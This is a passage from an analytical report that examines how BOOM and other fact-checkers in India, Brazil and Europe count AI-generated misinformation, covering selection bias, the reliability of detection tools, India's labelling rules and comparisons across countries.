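Chowdhury concludes that the new technology "continues to serve traditional narratives, primarily targeting religious minorities and democratic processes". The main evidence on minorities is a count of 97 fact-checks about Muslims in 2025, down from 183 in 2023 and 172 in 2024. Their share of all BOOM's fact-checks fell from 15.4% in 2023 to 13.3% in 2024 and 9.1% in 2025.

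Hostility towards Muslims may not have fallen, because BOOM seems to have changed what it counted. The earlier figures, 183 and 172, are fact-checks of claims that targeted Muslims. The 97 are fact-checks under the topic "Islamophobia", and BOOM codes topics separately from targets. For example, the annual report lists the forged letter in which Kejriwal sought benefits for Muslims as election disinformation. Another 46 items concern Bangladesh, and many of those accuse Muslims of attacking Hindus. A count by target could include items like these, so 97 is probably too low to compare with the earlier figures. Muslims may well have remained the most frequent target, but we can't tell from the published numbers whether they faced more or fewer false claims than in 2024.

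Even if Muslims did remain the main target, that wouldn't show that AI was used to target them. Most of the examples Chowdhury gives under "Islamophobia" are real videos with false captions. One, from Mexico, circulated as footage of a Hindu girl burned to death in India's Murshidabad district. Chowdhury does not say how many of the 97 items involved AI.

The targets of the AI items changed. In 2024 AI fakes targeted the cricketer Virat Kohli more often than any other public figure, with six fact-checks, some of them about adverts for casino and betting apps. In 2025 military leaders accounted for 22 fact-checks. Some of those deepfakes exploited religious divisions, and one showed the army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, announcing a plan to cut the number of non-Hindu soldiers by more than half. But slop and the deepfake campaign together make up 56% of the AI total. Unless many of those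 items were also about minorities or elections, "primarily" is wrong for AI-generated content, even if it holds for BOOM's fact-checks as a whole.

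## How claims are chosen and identified as AI-generated

In January 2025, before Delhi's assembly election, the AAP posted an AI-made video tour of Modi's supposed new residence on Instagram and X. The Hindi caption said that a video of the "royal palace" had reached the public for the first time. BOOM's 20.5% figure depends on decisions at three stages. Before this video could count towards the AI total, a journalist had to choose it from everything in circulation, someone had to establish that AI had made it, and staff had to code it as AI-generated.

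### Choosing a claim

BOOM's journalists follow the news and social media, paying particular attention to what politicians say. Readers also tag BOOM on Facebook and X or forward suspicious messages to its WhatsApp tipline. Journalists cannot search private WhatsApp chats, so they depend on readers to send them what circulates there. Public posts on X are much easier to find. In January 2025, 41.5% of the fact-checks BOOM published dealt with claims that verified accounts had shared on X.

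According to BOOM's *How Do We Really Fact-Check Stories*, the journalists ask whether a candidate post makes a direct claim, how viral it is in shares, views and forwards, and whether it could affect people's lives or opinions. The palace tour was a strong candidate because it came from the party then governing Delhi and made a specific claim about the prime minister.

After investigating, the journalists also ask whether the evidence "completely debunks the claim". A false, viral post can therefore be left out of the database because nobody could prove it false. BOOM's published method allows for inconclusive articles, but a newsroom with little time has good reason to prefer claims it can settle.

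Other fact-checkers drop claims for similar reasons. A researcher worked inside AFP's French fact-checking unit for 18 months from December 2021 and collected data on 944 hoaxes. The team left some claims unchecked because it could not find definitive evidence or did not have enough time, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. If BOOM works in the same way, its count will over-represent AI fakes that are easy to prove. A picture with a chatbot's watermark is quick to debunk, while a cloned voice on a poor phone recording may take days to check without a conclusive result.

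BOOM's deputy editor leads "a small team of fact-checkers spread across India", according to the Reuters Institute. BOOM published 1,067 fact-checks in 2025, about three a day. Output hardly rose during the war with Pakistan, when false claims were widespread, so the newsroom's capacity probably limited how many claims it could check. If so, each AI item that BOOM checks leaves less time to check other false claims.

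### Meta's fact-checking programme

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began working with professional fact-checkers in December 2016, and BOOM became its first Indian partner in 2018. Partners rate posts on Meta's platforms, and Meta labels the ones they rate false and may show them to fewer people. By July 2022 Meta had 11 partners in India, more than in any other country, according to its *Expanding Our Third-Party Fact Checking Program in India* (2022). Storyboard18's *Meta boosts India fact-checking programme with PTI partnership* reports that the news agency PTI later became the twelfth.

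The programme gives BOOM a financial reason to look for false posts on Facebook and Instagram. That may have led it to some AI items, since most of the celebrity health scams BOOM debunked in 2024 were sponsored videos on Facebook. It would also have led it to plenty of recycled footage, so the net effect could have raised or lowered the AI share.

The programme probably doesn't explain the rise from 2024 to 2025, because it operated in India in both years. On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the programme would end in the United States. Hindustan Times reported that Meta emailed its Indian partners that day to say their 2025 contracts would not change, although Meta could cancel them with one month's notice.

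Meta renewed many fact-checking contracts outside the United States until the end of 2026, but often for much less money, according to Indicator. In February 2026 The Wire, citing The Hindu, reported that Meta was cutting Indian fact-checkers' fees by between a third and a half for six months, and that smaller organisations might lay off staff. These cuts came too late to explain why BOOM's output fell in the second half of 2025. They could reduce its output in 2026, and a smaller staff would have even more reason to choose claims it can settle quickly.

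Meta plans to eventually replace the programme with Community Notes, where ordinary users write the corrections. In September 2026 Meta was testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, and its Oversight Board urged it to keep professional fact-checking alongside them, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

In the US, the volunteers who write Community Notes and professional fact-checkers were mostly correcting different posts. Meta says that notes appear on twice as many US posts a day as fact-checkers' labels once did, but Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found a note on only 3% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. A count of Indian notes could therefore give a very different AI share from BOOM's, even if the volunteers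 and BOOM both identified AI perfectly.

### How much selection could change the AI share

A simple formula shows how far the choice of claims can move the result. Suppose that $T_A$ AI-made false items and $T_O$ other false items circulate in a year. BOOM checks each AI item with probability $c_A$ and each of the others with probability $c_O$. On average it will then publish $T_A c_A$ fact-checks about AI and $T_O c_O$ about everything else. Dividing the first by the second gives

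$$\underbrace{\frac{T_A c_A}{T_O c_O}}_{\text{observed odds}} = \underbrace{\frac{T_A}{T_O}}_{\text{true odds}} \times w, \qquad w = \frac{c_A}{c_O}$$

The odds are the number of AI items divided by the number of other items, so a share of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The factor *w* is how many times as likely BOOM is to check an AI item as another false item. If *w* is 1, BOOM has no preference, and the AI share of the items it debunks matches the AI share of all false items.

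In 2025 BOOM debunked 219 AI-generated items and 848 others, so the observed odds were 219 to 848, or 0.258. If 5% of the false items in circulation were AI-generated, the true odds were 5 to 95, or 0.053, and *w* must have been about 4.9 (0.258 ÷ 0.053). The table gives the same calculation for other possible shares.

| If AI made this share of false items | *w* must have been |
|---|---|
| 1% | 25.6 |
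| 5% | 4.9 |
| 10% | 2.3 |
| 20.5% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0.6 |

Each of these rows is plausible. A newsroom that finds AI interesting could easily be five times as likely to check a deepfake as a mislabelled video. It could also be less likely to check an AI item if most of them are dull pictures of animals. BOOM's count alone is therefore weak evidence of the true share.

The count is more informative about change. The observed odds were 108 to 1,183 in 2024, or 0.091, and rose by a factor of about 2.8 in a year. If *w* stayed the same, it cancels out of the ratio between the two years, so the true odds rose by the same factor. With *w* fixed at 4.9, the true share would have risen from 1.8% to 5%. But the data also fit a true share of 5% in both years, with *w* rising from 1.7 to 4.9. If *w* rose by half, the true odds rose by a factor of about 1.9.

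There are several reasons why *w* might have risen:

- Readers who had heard more about deepfakes may have sent more of them to the tipline.
- BOOM spent part of 2025 investigating the X accounts that posted deepfakes of Indian commanders. Journalists who already watch an account will find its next fake sooner.
- Watermarks and detection tools may have made AI items quicker to prove than they were in 2024.
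- The 2024 general election drew BOOM towards a subject with few AI fakes. Leaving out that election and the 2025 Bihar election lowers the rise in the odds from 2.8 times to 2.5.

The chance that an AI-generated fake gets fact-checked might also have fallen. As AI video improves, fewer readers suspect it, and journalists find it harder to prove that it is AI-generated. Editors may tire of covering it. AI also makes it easier to produce many versions of the same fake, which BOOM can cover in one article. If every version counts as a separate false item, each one is less likely to get its own fact-check.

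Outside evidence suggests that the supply of AI fakes grew. According to Indicator, OpenAI dropped its ban on generating photorealistic images of real people in March 2025, and Google then loosened its own protections. OpenAI's Sora later launched without basic safeguards against impersonation. BOOM's AI count didn't rise immediately, and April was its lowest month of the first half, but the surge in the second half is consistent with the spread of better video tools.

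The timing also makes it harder to believe that only *w* changed. The odds rose by a factor of 2.75 between the first and second halves of 2025, almost as much as between the two full years. For selection to explain all of that, BOOM's preference for AI items over others would have had to nearly triple within a few months. *w* probably increased somewhat, given the investigation of the X network, but a real increase in AI fakes probably accounts for most of the rise in the odds.

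### Establishing that AI made it

BOOM's published method covers reverse image searches, official data and calls to the people involved, but does not mention AI detection. Its individual fact-checks and reports show what the journalists do in practice.

AI-generated content is easiest to identify when it carries a visible mark, such as the Grok watermark on the Kumbh pictures of Elon Musk and several wrestlers. The journalists used Hive Moderation, a detection tool, to confirm that those pictures were AI-generated. A visible watermark is strong evidence, but anyone can crop it out.

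Google embeds an invisible watermark called SynthID in the output of its AI models and offers a tool to detect it. In spring 2026 people shared two pictures of Modi on the campaign trail that seemed to show staged photo opportunities. In one he posed with women workers in front of a large camera crew, and in the other he held coconuts under a tree. Google's tool flagged both as created or edited with AI, as Rizwan reports, and the coconut picture also had a visible mark from Google's Gemini.

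If a check finds no SynthID watermark, the picture may still have come from an AI model that doesn't use it. Finding the watermark shows that someone used Google's AI, but not whether they generated the whole scene or retouched a real photograph. That distinction hardly matters for the Modi pictures, but it would for a real news photograph that someone had only sharpened.

When there is no watermark, BOOM often uses detection tools. After the crowd crush at the Kumbh, people shared an image of a letter in which the Hindu preacher Dheerendra Shastri supposedly predicted the disaster. The tools Hive and SightEngine each gave a 95% likelihood that the image was AI-generated. In 2026, Hive gave a likelihood of 99.9% for a supposed CCTV picture of Locket Chatterjee, a former BJP member of parliament, at a rival party's office.

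Such scores look more certain than they are, because even the best methods can calculate only a likelihood and cannot settle whether a file is synthetic or authentic, according to Tech Policy Press. A score of 95% also doesn't mean that the tool is right 95% of the time. How often it is right depends on the files people give it. For example, a hypothetical tool might catch 90% of AI images and wrongly flag 5% of genuine ones. If half the images BOOM submits are AI-made, about 95% of the tool's flags will be correct, but if only a tenth are AI-made, two-thirds will be correct. The tools are therefore most useful when journalists already have other reasons to suspect a file.

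Content from Indian social media is hard for these tools to assess. WhatsApp compresses images and video, which can destroy the fine traces that detection software relies on. Software trained mostly on English speech may also do worse on Hindi, Bengali or Tamil. BOOM reports scores for its cases but no error rates for this kind of material. Using two tools helps less than it seems to, because both may fail on the same compressed file.

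Tracing the original avoids much of this uncertainty. When a video showed the army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, criticising the government's Afghanistan policy, BOOM found the real press conference of 30 May. He had spoken there about defence preparedness, according to Inshorts' *Deepfake shared as army chief criticising central govt policies*. An original like this can prove that the general never said the words, but a human mimic could have dubbed the clip, so BOOM still relied on detection tools to show that AI produced them.

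No original footage of the palace tour existed. BOOM sent the video to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which it describes as a partner and a public awareness platform. The unit supplied further evidence that the whole video was AI-generated. A second opinion from specialists is probably more useful than another automated score. But the unit also examines files for other Indian fact-checkers, so if it misjudges a type of fake, several organisations could repeat the mistake in their counts.

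### How errors would affect the count

The AI share would be too high if staff wrongly marked other items as AI-generated. If they did so for 3% of the non-AI items in 2025, about 26 of the 219 items counted as AI-generated would be mistakes, and the correct share would be 18.1%. The share would be too low if staff missed AI items. If they recognised only 80% of the AI items they debunked, the correct number would be about 274 and the share 25.7%. Missed cases seem more likely, because journalists can debunk an altered video by finding the original, without asking what software altered it.

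If a fake deceives the journalists completely, BOOM never publishes a fact-check of it, so the fake is missing from both the AI total and the overall total. This lowers *w* in the formula above.

Mislabelling in either direction is unlikely to explain the doubling. If the true AI share had stayed at its 2024 level of 8.4%, BOOM would have debunked about 89 AI items in 2025. The other 130 items it labelled as AI would be false alarms, so staff would have mislabelled more than one in eight of the items that weren't AI-generated. Better detection more plausibly explains part of the rise. If staff had missed half of the AI items they debunked in 2024 and none in 2025, the true 2024 share would have been about 17% and the increase would be modest. But BOOM would then have overlooked AI in more than 100 of the items it investigated in 2024.

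### What counts as AI

Many of the items BOOM counts as AI-generated are only partly artificial. They include the videos of General Chauhan and Manoj Bajpayee, which consisted largely of genuine footage. Including them seems reasonable, since AI produced the false part of each. Counting only wholly synthetic items would give a lower figure. For example, removing all 45 deepfakes of prominent Indians from the AI total would reduce the share from 20.5% to 16.3%.

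BOOM has not published a rule for such cases. One possible model is a World Economic Forum article on Indian election deepfakes (2024), which separates "manipulated" from "AI-generated" items by how people used generative AI and classifies fakes made with basic editing software as "cheapfakes".

Chowdhury uses "AI-related", "AI-generated", "AI-led" and "AI-edited" without defining them, and applies the first two to the same series of totals, although the two can mean different things. For example, if BOOM shows that a video dismissed as a deepfake is real, the fact-check is AI-related but the video is not AI-generated. If the 219 include fact-checks like this, the share of AI-generated content is below 20.5%.

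A smaller inconsistency is that the January 2025 report gives the number of AI items on the Kumbh as four in the overview and seven in the section on the festival. The seven are all images of celebrities, so the AI-made letter from Shastri would be an eighth, unless staff counted it among the seven. Perhaps someone wrote the overview before the count was complete, or used a narrower definition.

BOOM also codes each item by type of falsehood. In January it classed 21 of its 89 fact-checks (23.6%) as "fabricated", the same as the number of AI items. This may be a coincidence. But if the numbers match because staff put AI items under "fabricated", they would need another category for letters forged with ordinary software.

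### India's labelling rules

India gave AI-made media a legal definition in amendments to its internet rules, which were published on 10 February 2026 and took effect ten days later (Gazette of India, 2026). The amendments define "synthetically generated information" as audio, images and video created or altered artificially or by algorithm. The result must also look authentic and be likely to pass for a real person or event, according to ThePrint's account of the ministry's guidance. Routine edits such as colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression are exempt if they don't distort the meaning.

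The legal category differs from BOOM's AI items. It excludes text and AI images that nobody would mistake for reality, such as cartoons. But the phrase "artificially or algorithmically" does not require generative AI, so the category may include a convincing fake that someone made by hand in an image editor. If BOOM applied the legal definition to the same fakes, its AI share could change.

Most of the duties fall on platforms. They must label synthetic content prominently, embed metadata or other markers of its origin and prevent users from removing them, according to Raghuvanshi, who summarised the rules for the site LatestLaws. Users must declare whether what they upload is synthetic, and platforms must check those declarations. A platform that fails to do so risks losing its legal protection. Platforms must also remove unlawful content within three hours of a court order or an authorised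 government notice, down from 36 hours. Akash Karmakar, a lawyer, told Reuters that the new limit is "practically impossible" to meet.

The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* identified at least 19 AI-generated videos about four state elections, the first held under the labelling rules. The videos circulated between January and April 2026, and neither the users who posted them nor the platforms had labelled any of the 19. Several came from official accounts of the BJP, the Congress party and the DMK, a party in Tamil Nadu, although the Election Commission had told parties to mark such material prominently.

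The Quint's journalists found the videos by searching for keywords and did not count how many AI videos carried labels, so the number 19 is not a compliance rate. The period also began seven weeks before the rules took effect, so some of the videos may have appeared when platforms had no duty to label them. The same problem affects a study by the Dutch foundation DAHRD, described by Rizwan, which found 432 AI-generated posts about Assam between November 2025 and early April 2026, most of them without a disclosure. Both findings show that unlabelled AI content was easy to find, but neither shows whether the rules helped. In August 2026 the government was still asking Meta to detect and remove deepfakes faster, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt asks Meta to revamp algorithms, curb spread of propaganda* (2026).

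Some of The Quint's 19 videos would probably never enter BOOM's database because they contained no false claim for a fact-checker to test. Several broke the Election Commission's advice on labelling, but they only promoted a party's manifesto or achievements and did not appear to spread misinformation.

If platforms start labelling most AI content, the AI-generated share of BOOM's debunks could fall. Fewer people would mistake a labelled video for real footage, so fewer would send it to the tipline. Faster removals would also stop some fakes before they spread widely enough for BOOM to check them.

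Labels could also push the AI-generated share up. An embedded marker would let journalists prove in minutes that AI made a video, and a small team has more reason to pick an item that is easy to prove. The marker would help most when a video loses its label as it moves between platforms. For instance, the AI video about anti-Hindu violence in Bangladesh had a label on Instagram, but the copies on X did not. However, ordinary metadata would not survive a screen recording, and people who want to deceive can choose tools that add no marker.

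BOOM could make its 2026 figures easier to interpret by recording whether each AI-generated item was labeled as such when first posted and whether the viral copies kept the label.

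## Counts by other fact-checkers

Several fact-checkers in other countries saw a rise as large as BOOM's or larger, so local factors probably don't explain most of BOOM's rise. They may have contributed, though. India held a general election in 2024 but not in 2025, and BOOM spent part of 2025 tracking a network of accounts that posted deepfakes of Indian commanders.

AI-generated content accounted for 4.6% of the checks by Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking agency, in 2024 and 25% in 2025, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). The EU-funded European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) counts the articles its network of fact-checkers publishes each month. EDMO's *Disinformation in January suggests that the EU overturns national elections* (2025) put the share about AI-generated content at 8% for January 2025. A year later it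 was 20%, according to EDMO's *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe* (2026).

| Fact-checker | Period | AI items | Other fact-checks | AI share | AI items per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOOM | 2024 | 108 | 1,183 | 8.4% | 9.1 |
| BOOM | 2025 | 219 | 848 | 20.5% | 25.8 |
| Lupa | 2024 | 39 | about 809 | 4.6% | 4.8 |
| Lupa | 2025 | 159 | about 477 | 25% | 33.3 |
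| EDMO network | January 2025 | 128 | 1,514 | 7.8% | 8.5 |
| EDMO network | January 2026 | 325 | 1,308 | 19.9% | 24.8 |

The last column shows the odds from the selection formula, multiplied by 100. The odds rose by a factor of 2.8 at BOOM, 2.9 in the EDMO network and 6.9 at Lupa.

### Lupa's figures for Brazil

Agência Brasil gives the number of AI items and their share of Lupa's checks, but not the total number of checks. If 39 items were 4.6% of the checks in 2024, Lupa made about 848 that year. If 159 items were 25% in 2025, it made about 636, or between 624 and 649 if the 25% is rounded.

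Lupa's output fell by about a quarter in 2025, and its non-AI checks fell by about 41%. As at BOOM, the drop in non-AI checks raised the AI share, which grew more than fivefold while the number of AI items roughly quadrupled. If Lupa had made as many non-AI checks in 2025 as in 2024, its AI share would have been 16.4%. The same calculation for BOOM gives 15.6%, so most of the gap between Lupa's 25% and BOOM's 20.5% comes from Lupa's steeper drop in non-AI checks. Brazil held municipal elections in October 2024 and had no nationwide vote in 2025, which may explain part of that drop.

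Lupa's AI items differed from BOOM's. Lupa found that people used AI mainly for scams in 2024, such as deepfakes of celebrities advertising fraudulent websites. In 2025, almost 45% of the AI items had an ideological slant, up from 33% in 2024, and their number rose from about 13 to about 71. The other AI items rose from about 26 to about 88, so scams and other non-political fakes probably increased too.

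More than three-quarters of Lupa's AI items in 2025 used the face or voice of a well-known person, usually a political leader. Lupa counted 36 fakes targeting President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, 33 targeting his predecessor Jair Bolsonaro and 30 targeting the Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes. BOOM reported a similar AI share, but its material was rather different, with slop making up more than a third of its AI total.

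The platforms where Lupa found misinformation also changed. WhatsApp's share fell from almost 90% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, while the short-video apps TikTok and Kwai became more important. Lupa attributes this to false content spreading across more platforms, but the figures would look the same if its staff had started spending more time on TikTok and Kwai. Those apps probably carry more AI video than WhatsApp chats, so a change in where Lupa looked could have raised the share of AI content in its count even if Brazilians were sharing the same things as before.

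### The European figures month by month

EDMO collects its data through a monthly questionnaire. Between 30 and 38 organisations in the EU and Norway answered it in the months below, and the group varied from month to month. The figures come from EDMO's briefs and, for July 2026, from Jornal Económico's *Desinformação criada com recurso à IA volta a aumentar* (2026).

| Month | All fact-checks | AI-related | AI share |
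|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1,642 | 128 | 7.8% |
| May 2025 | 1,760 | 110 | 6.3% |
| June 2025 | 1,502 | 147 | 9.8% |
| July 2025 | 1,483 | 152 | 10.2% |
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12.2% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 15.7% |
| January 2026 | 1,633 | 325 | 19.9% |
| February 2026 | 1,253 | 211 | 16.8% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20.0% |
| April 2026 | 1,644 | 236 | 14.4% |
| May 2026 | 1,558 | 175 | 11.2% |
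| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15.4% |
| July 2026 | 1,397 | 253 | 18.1% |

According to EDMO's comments, the share in April 2025 was close to May's, and November's was about 14%. June and October 2025 each set a record high.

In Europe, EDMO's members published 1,642 fact-checks in January 2025 and 1,633 in January 2026. Those about AI-generated content rose by 197, while all others fell by 206. Because the total hardly changed, a drop in output can't explain the rise in AI's share, as it might for BOOM and Lupa.

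The series also gives some indication of how BOOM's AI share may have changed within the second half of 2025, when BOOM published no monthly counts. BOOM's share rose from 12.9% in the first half of the year to 29.0% in the second. In Europe, the share was 7.9% across January, May and June, and 12.8% across July, October and December. The European rise was smaller but came at the same time, and it was gradual, at two to four points a month from October to January. If India followed the same course, BOOM's 146 AI items in the second half probably built up towards December rather than all coming from one burst around the Bihar election.

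AI's share of fact-checks was lower in Europe throughout. It was about 10% in the six months of 2025 shown in the table, half of BOOM's figure for the year. Part of the difference may be due to what the newsrooms check. Several EDMO members spend much of their time on politicians' statements, which rarely involve AI. One example is a claim by Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, that Brussels wanted to abolish a pension benefit.

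EDMO's briefs do not define AI-generated content in detail. In 2025 they mostly referred to stories "using AI-generated content". From December, starting with *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (EDMO, 2026), they referred to content "created or manipulated" with AI. If some members took this to include real footage retouched with AI, the new wording could account for a little of the winter rise. But the share was already rising before the wording changed, and it later fell under the new wording.

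### The fall in spring 2026

EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025) forecast that the AI share would keep growing, because new video and image generators had come out and many producers of false content were switching to AI. The share grew until January 2026 and then fluctuated. Between March and May 2026, the number of AI-related fact-checks fell by almost half.

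EDMO's *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026) offers two possible reasons for the April drop. There were fewer big crises than in the first three months of the year, and OpenAI had discontinued its video app, Sora. The first reason fits the figures better. The share was down to 11% in May, according to EDMO's *Hantavirus disinformation rekindles COVID and vaccines conspiracy theories* (2026), but it recovered in June and July without Sora, so people evidently had other tools. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) attributes the June increase mostly to a trend for AI-made videos of football fans, many of them sexualised. One viral clip showed a supporter dressed as Hitler at a Germany match.

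In May, June and July 2026, AI fakes' share of European fact-checkers' work was between 1.6 and 1.8 times its level a year earlier. In January it had been 2.6 times as high, so year-on-year growth had slowed. BOOM has no count for 2026, and the European figures are a reason not to assume that BOOM's share stayed near 29% or kept climbing.

EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) lists the five false stories that circulated most widely in Europe in September. One consisted of AI-generated content about floods in Nepal and Tibet, and another mixed AI-generated and misleading material about Ukrainians supposedly taken to the front by force.

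### AI in the fact-checks on the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In March, 665 of the network's 1,690 fact-checks (39%) concerned the war, according to EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026). People used AI to show strikes on Tel Aviv, an Israeli battalion surrendering to Hezbollah and Iranian officials disguised in women's clothes.

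EDMO does not say how many of the 338 AI items in March were about the war, but the April figures allow a rough estimate. War fact-checks fell to 174 in April, and AI items fell to 236. Let *a* be the AI share among fact-checks on the war and *b* the share among all others, and suppose that neither changed between the two months. Then

$$665a + 1025b = 338, \qquad 174a + 1470b = 236$$

The solution is *a* ≈ 32% and *b* ≈ 12%. The assumption is shaky, because AI made up 17% of fact-checks in February, when the war had barely begun. If *b* was still 17% in March, *a* is about 25%. So AI probably accounted for between a quarter and a third of the network's fact-checks on the war. BOOM's figure for the June 2025 war was a little over a fifth.

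Some of these items may not have been AI-generated. In March, when a rumour spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead, people dismissed genuine videos of him as AI fakes. EDMO discusses this case, which it calls "reverse disinformation", in its section on AI. If members reported such fact-checks as AI-related, the count includes some real footage. BOOM also uses the term "AI-related", which could cover the same kind of case.

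### Full Fact's figures for Britain

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published four fact-checks in November 2024 about content that it suspected involved AI, and at least 27 in October 2025. Its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) presents these numbers as anecdotal. They compare only two months, and suspecting that AI was involved is a looser standard than publishing a finding that AI made something.

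Full Fact also states, in an undated line on its page of AI fact-checks, that AI-generated false content makes up "nearly a quarter" of everything it checks. That is close to the figures from BOOM and Lupa, but lower than the October count suggests. Full Fact published just over 750 fact-checks and related pieces in 2025, or about 63 a month. The 27 AI items in October would be 43% of an average month, and a larger share if related pieces were excluded from the total. October may have been unusual, since Full Fact partly attributes the high number to a flood of false claims about personal freedoms. Two hand-picked months can show that AI fakes, once rare in Full Fact's work, became routine, but they are weak evidence of how fast the share grew.

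Full Fact's figure of "nearly a quarter" is also notable because it checks newspapers, broadcasts and Hansard, the official record of Parliament, as well as social media. A newsroom that spends much of its time on government statistics should have a lower AI share than one that mostly checks viral posts, if both treat viral posts alike.

### Totals compiled from many fact-checkers

Lupa also looked beyond Brazil, using Fact Check Explorer, Google's search engine for fact-checks, to find 1,294 AI-related fact-checks in at least ten languages. *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that 160 were from 2023, 578 from 2025 and 205 from 2026 up to March.

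Ferreira gives no number for 2024, but it can be calculated from the other figures. The study dates 81.2% of its cases, or about 1,051, to between January 2024 and March 2026. Subtracting the 578 cases from 2025 and the 205 from early 2026 leaves about 268 for 2024. The yearly count rose by two-thirds in 2024 and by 116% in 2025. BOOM's count of AI items rose by only 11% in 2024 and by 103% in 2025.

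Lupa's study has no count of all fact-checks, so it can't be used to calculate the share that involved AI. It also missed most of the relevant articles. EDMO's members alone published 874 AI-related fact-checks in the first three months of 2026, more than four times as many as the study found worldwide. The study includes 111 cases in Portuguese across all years, but Lupa itself reported 198 AI items for 2024 and 2025 combined. The rise in the study's count could therefore partly reflect which fact-checks Google indexed or which ones used Lupa's search terms. An article from 2025 is more likely to include "deepfake" or "AI-generated" than one from 2023 about a similar fake.

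The website ImageWhisperer collects claims from Google's database and uses Google's AI model Gemini to label each one by type, method and subject. Its *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* puts the AI share at 32% (1,229 of 3,876 claims) for 1 January to 22 July 2026.

That 32% is weak evidence. If Gemini wrongly labelled one in ten of the non-AI claims as AI and missed none of the AI cases, the correct share would be 24%. The sample is also unstable. The number of claims in ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) fell by 56%, from 867 in April 2026 to 379 in May. The EDMO network's output fell by only 5% over the same period, so the database or the search probably returned fewer of the fact-checkers' articles. The yearly sample includes only four claims from BOOM, which published about 84 fact-checks a month in late 2025.

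### How independent the counts are

The sets of figures are not fully independent, because fact-checkers in different countries often respond to the same events. January 2025 was a record month for AI items at BOOM and in Europe, and the Los Angeles wildfires contributed to both records. The war between Israel and Iran added to both counts in June 2025. EDMO's *Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that AI-made videos of the conflict were the most widespread false content across the network. EDMO's editors pointed to cheap, realistic video generators and to a shortage of real footage after Israel asked people not to share pictures of places that had been hit.

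EDMO's *Ukraine, Gaza and elections* (2025) lists false content about the conflict between India and Pakistan among the four most widespread false stories in Europe in May 2025. Much of it was old or unrelated footage, as was much of what BOOM debunked about the conflict. This supports BOOM's account of that month, but the two counts overlap, since European fact-checkers could have debunked the same videos as BOOM.

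Duplicates within Europe can also affect EDMO's figures. EDMO described its January 2026 result as one in five verified false claims, but it counts articles. In October 2025, fact-checkers in eight countries debunked the same story about Hamburg banning music lessons, which could add eight articles to the total. AI images may be duplicated even more often, because a picture needs no translation. Three of the four most widespread stories that month were AI-generated, including fake videos of the Louvre theft and an image of Ukraine's president in platform shoes. If an average of three members checked each AI item and two checked each of the others, October's 210 AI articles would represent 70 separate fakes and the other 1,512 would represent 756 claims. The AI share would then fall from 12.2% to 8.5%.

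AI can also produce a separate fake for each country. After the US government released documents about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in January 2026, people circulated false images of him with Germany's chancellor, a Slovak politician and the Irish prime minister, according to EDMO's *Disinformation uses the Olympics to spread anti-Ukrainian false news* (2026). Earlier images of Epstein with Donald Trump had instead spread across several countries, according to EDMO's *From Spain to Poland, disinformation on migrants overflows Europe in July* (2025). Each local version adds a new item to any count, even though it may take only minutes to make.

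Fact-checkers also share tools and sources of income. More than 40 organisations in 30 countries have used the AI tools that Full Fact (2026) built for monitoring media and checking claims. Many fact-checkers, including BOOM, earn money from Meta's fact-checking programme. If better tools or keener editors raised the selection factor *w* in many newsrooms at once, all the counts could rise together.

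The counts make some explanations less likely. India's election calendar and BOOM's investigation of accounts on X cannot have raised the AI share in Europe or Brazil. A looser definition at BOOM also would not explain why the European odds rose by almost the same factor.

The fall in spring 2026 is evidence against the idea that only fact-checkers' interest changed. Growing interest and better tools should push the AI share up and keep it there, but the European share dropped from 20% to 11% in two months, then recovered to 18% in another two. Editors are unlikely to have lost interest in AI and regained it so quickly. The share seems to respond to what people make and share, even if newsrooms' attention to AI also affects it.

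Agreement on the size of the AI share is less informative. BOOM, Lupa and Full Fact all reported a share between a fifth and a quarter, but each chose which claims to check, and the EDMO network's share for 2025 was closer to a tenth. If the fact-checkers all preferred to check AI fakes, their figures could agree and still be far above the true share.

A count from another Indian fact-checker, such as Alt News or Newschecker, would test BOOM's figure more directly, because these organizations follow the same elections and many of the same accounts as BOOM. If one of them found that 10% of the content it debunked in 2025 was AI-generated, BOOM's choice of claims would seem to explain much of its 20.5%. A share near 20% would be weaker evidence in support of BOOM's figure, because Indian fact-checkers do not work independently of one another.

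## How much AI-made misinformation people see

Researchers can get closer than fact-checkers to what people actually see by sampling posts and recording how many views each one received.

### Debunks, posts and views

Suppose 1,000 false posts appear on a platform in a week. Users made 200 of them with AI, and these average 1,000 views. The other 800, mostly recycled footage, average 4,750 views. A fact-checker debunks 25 of the posts and includes ten AI-made ones because they are new and easy to prove false.

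| What is counted | AI-made | Total | AI-made share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debunks | 10 | 25 | 40% |
| False posts | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Views of false posts | 200,000 | 4,000,000 | 5% |

All three shares are correct, but only the last measures what people saw. It is also the least stable. If one AI-made post gains another 3.8 million views, the AI-made share of views rises to 51%, while the other two shares stay the same.

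The share of AI fakes also depends on the total used. If AI fakes get 5% of the views of false posts, and false posts get a tenth of all views on the platform, then AI fakes get 0.5% of all views.

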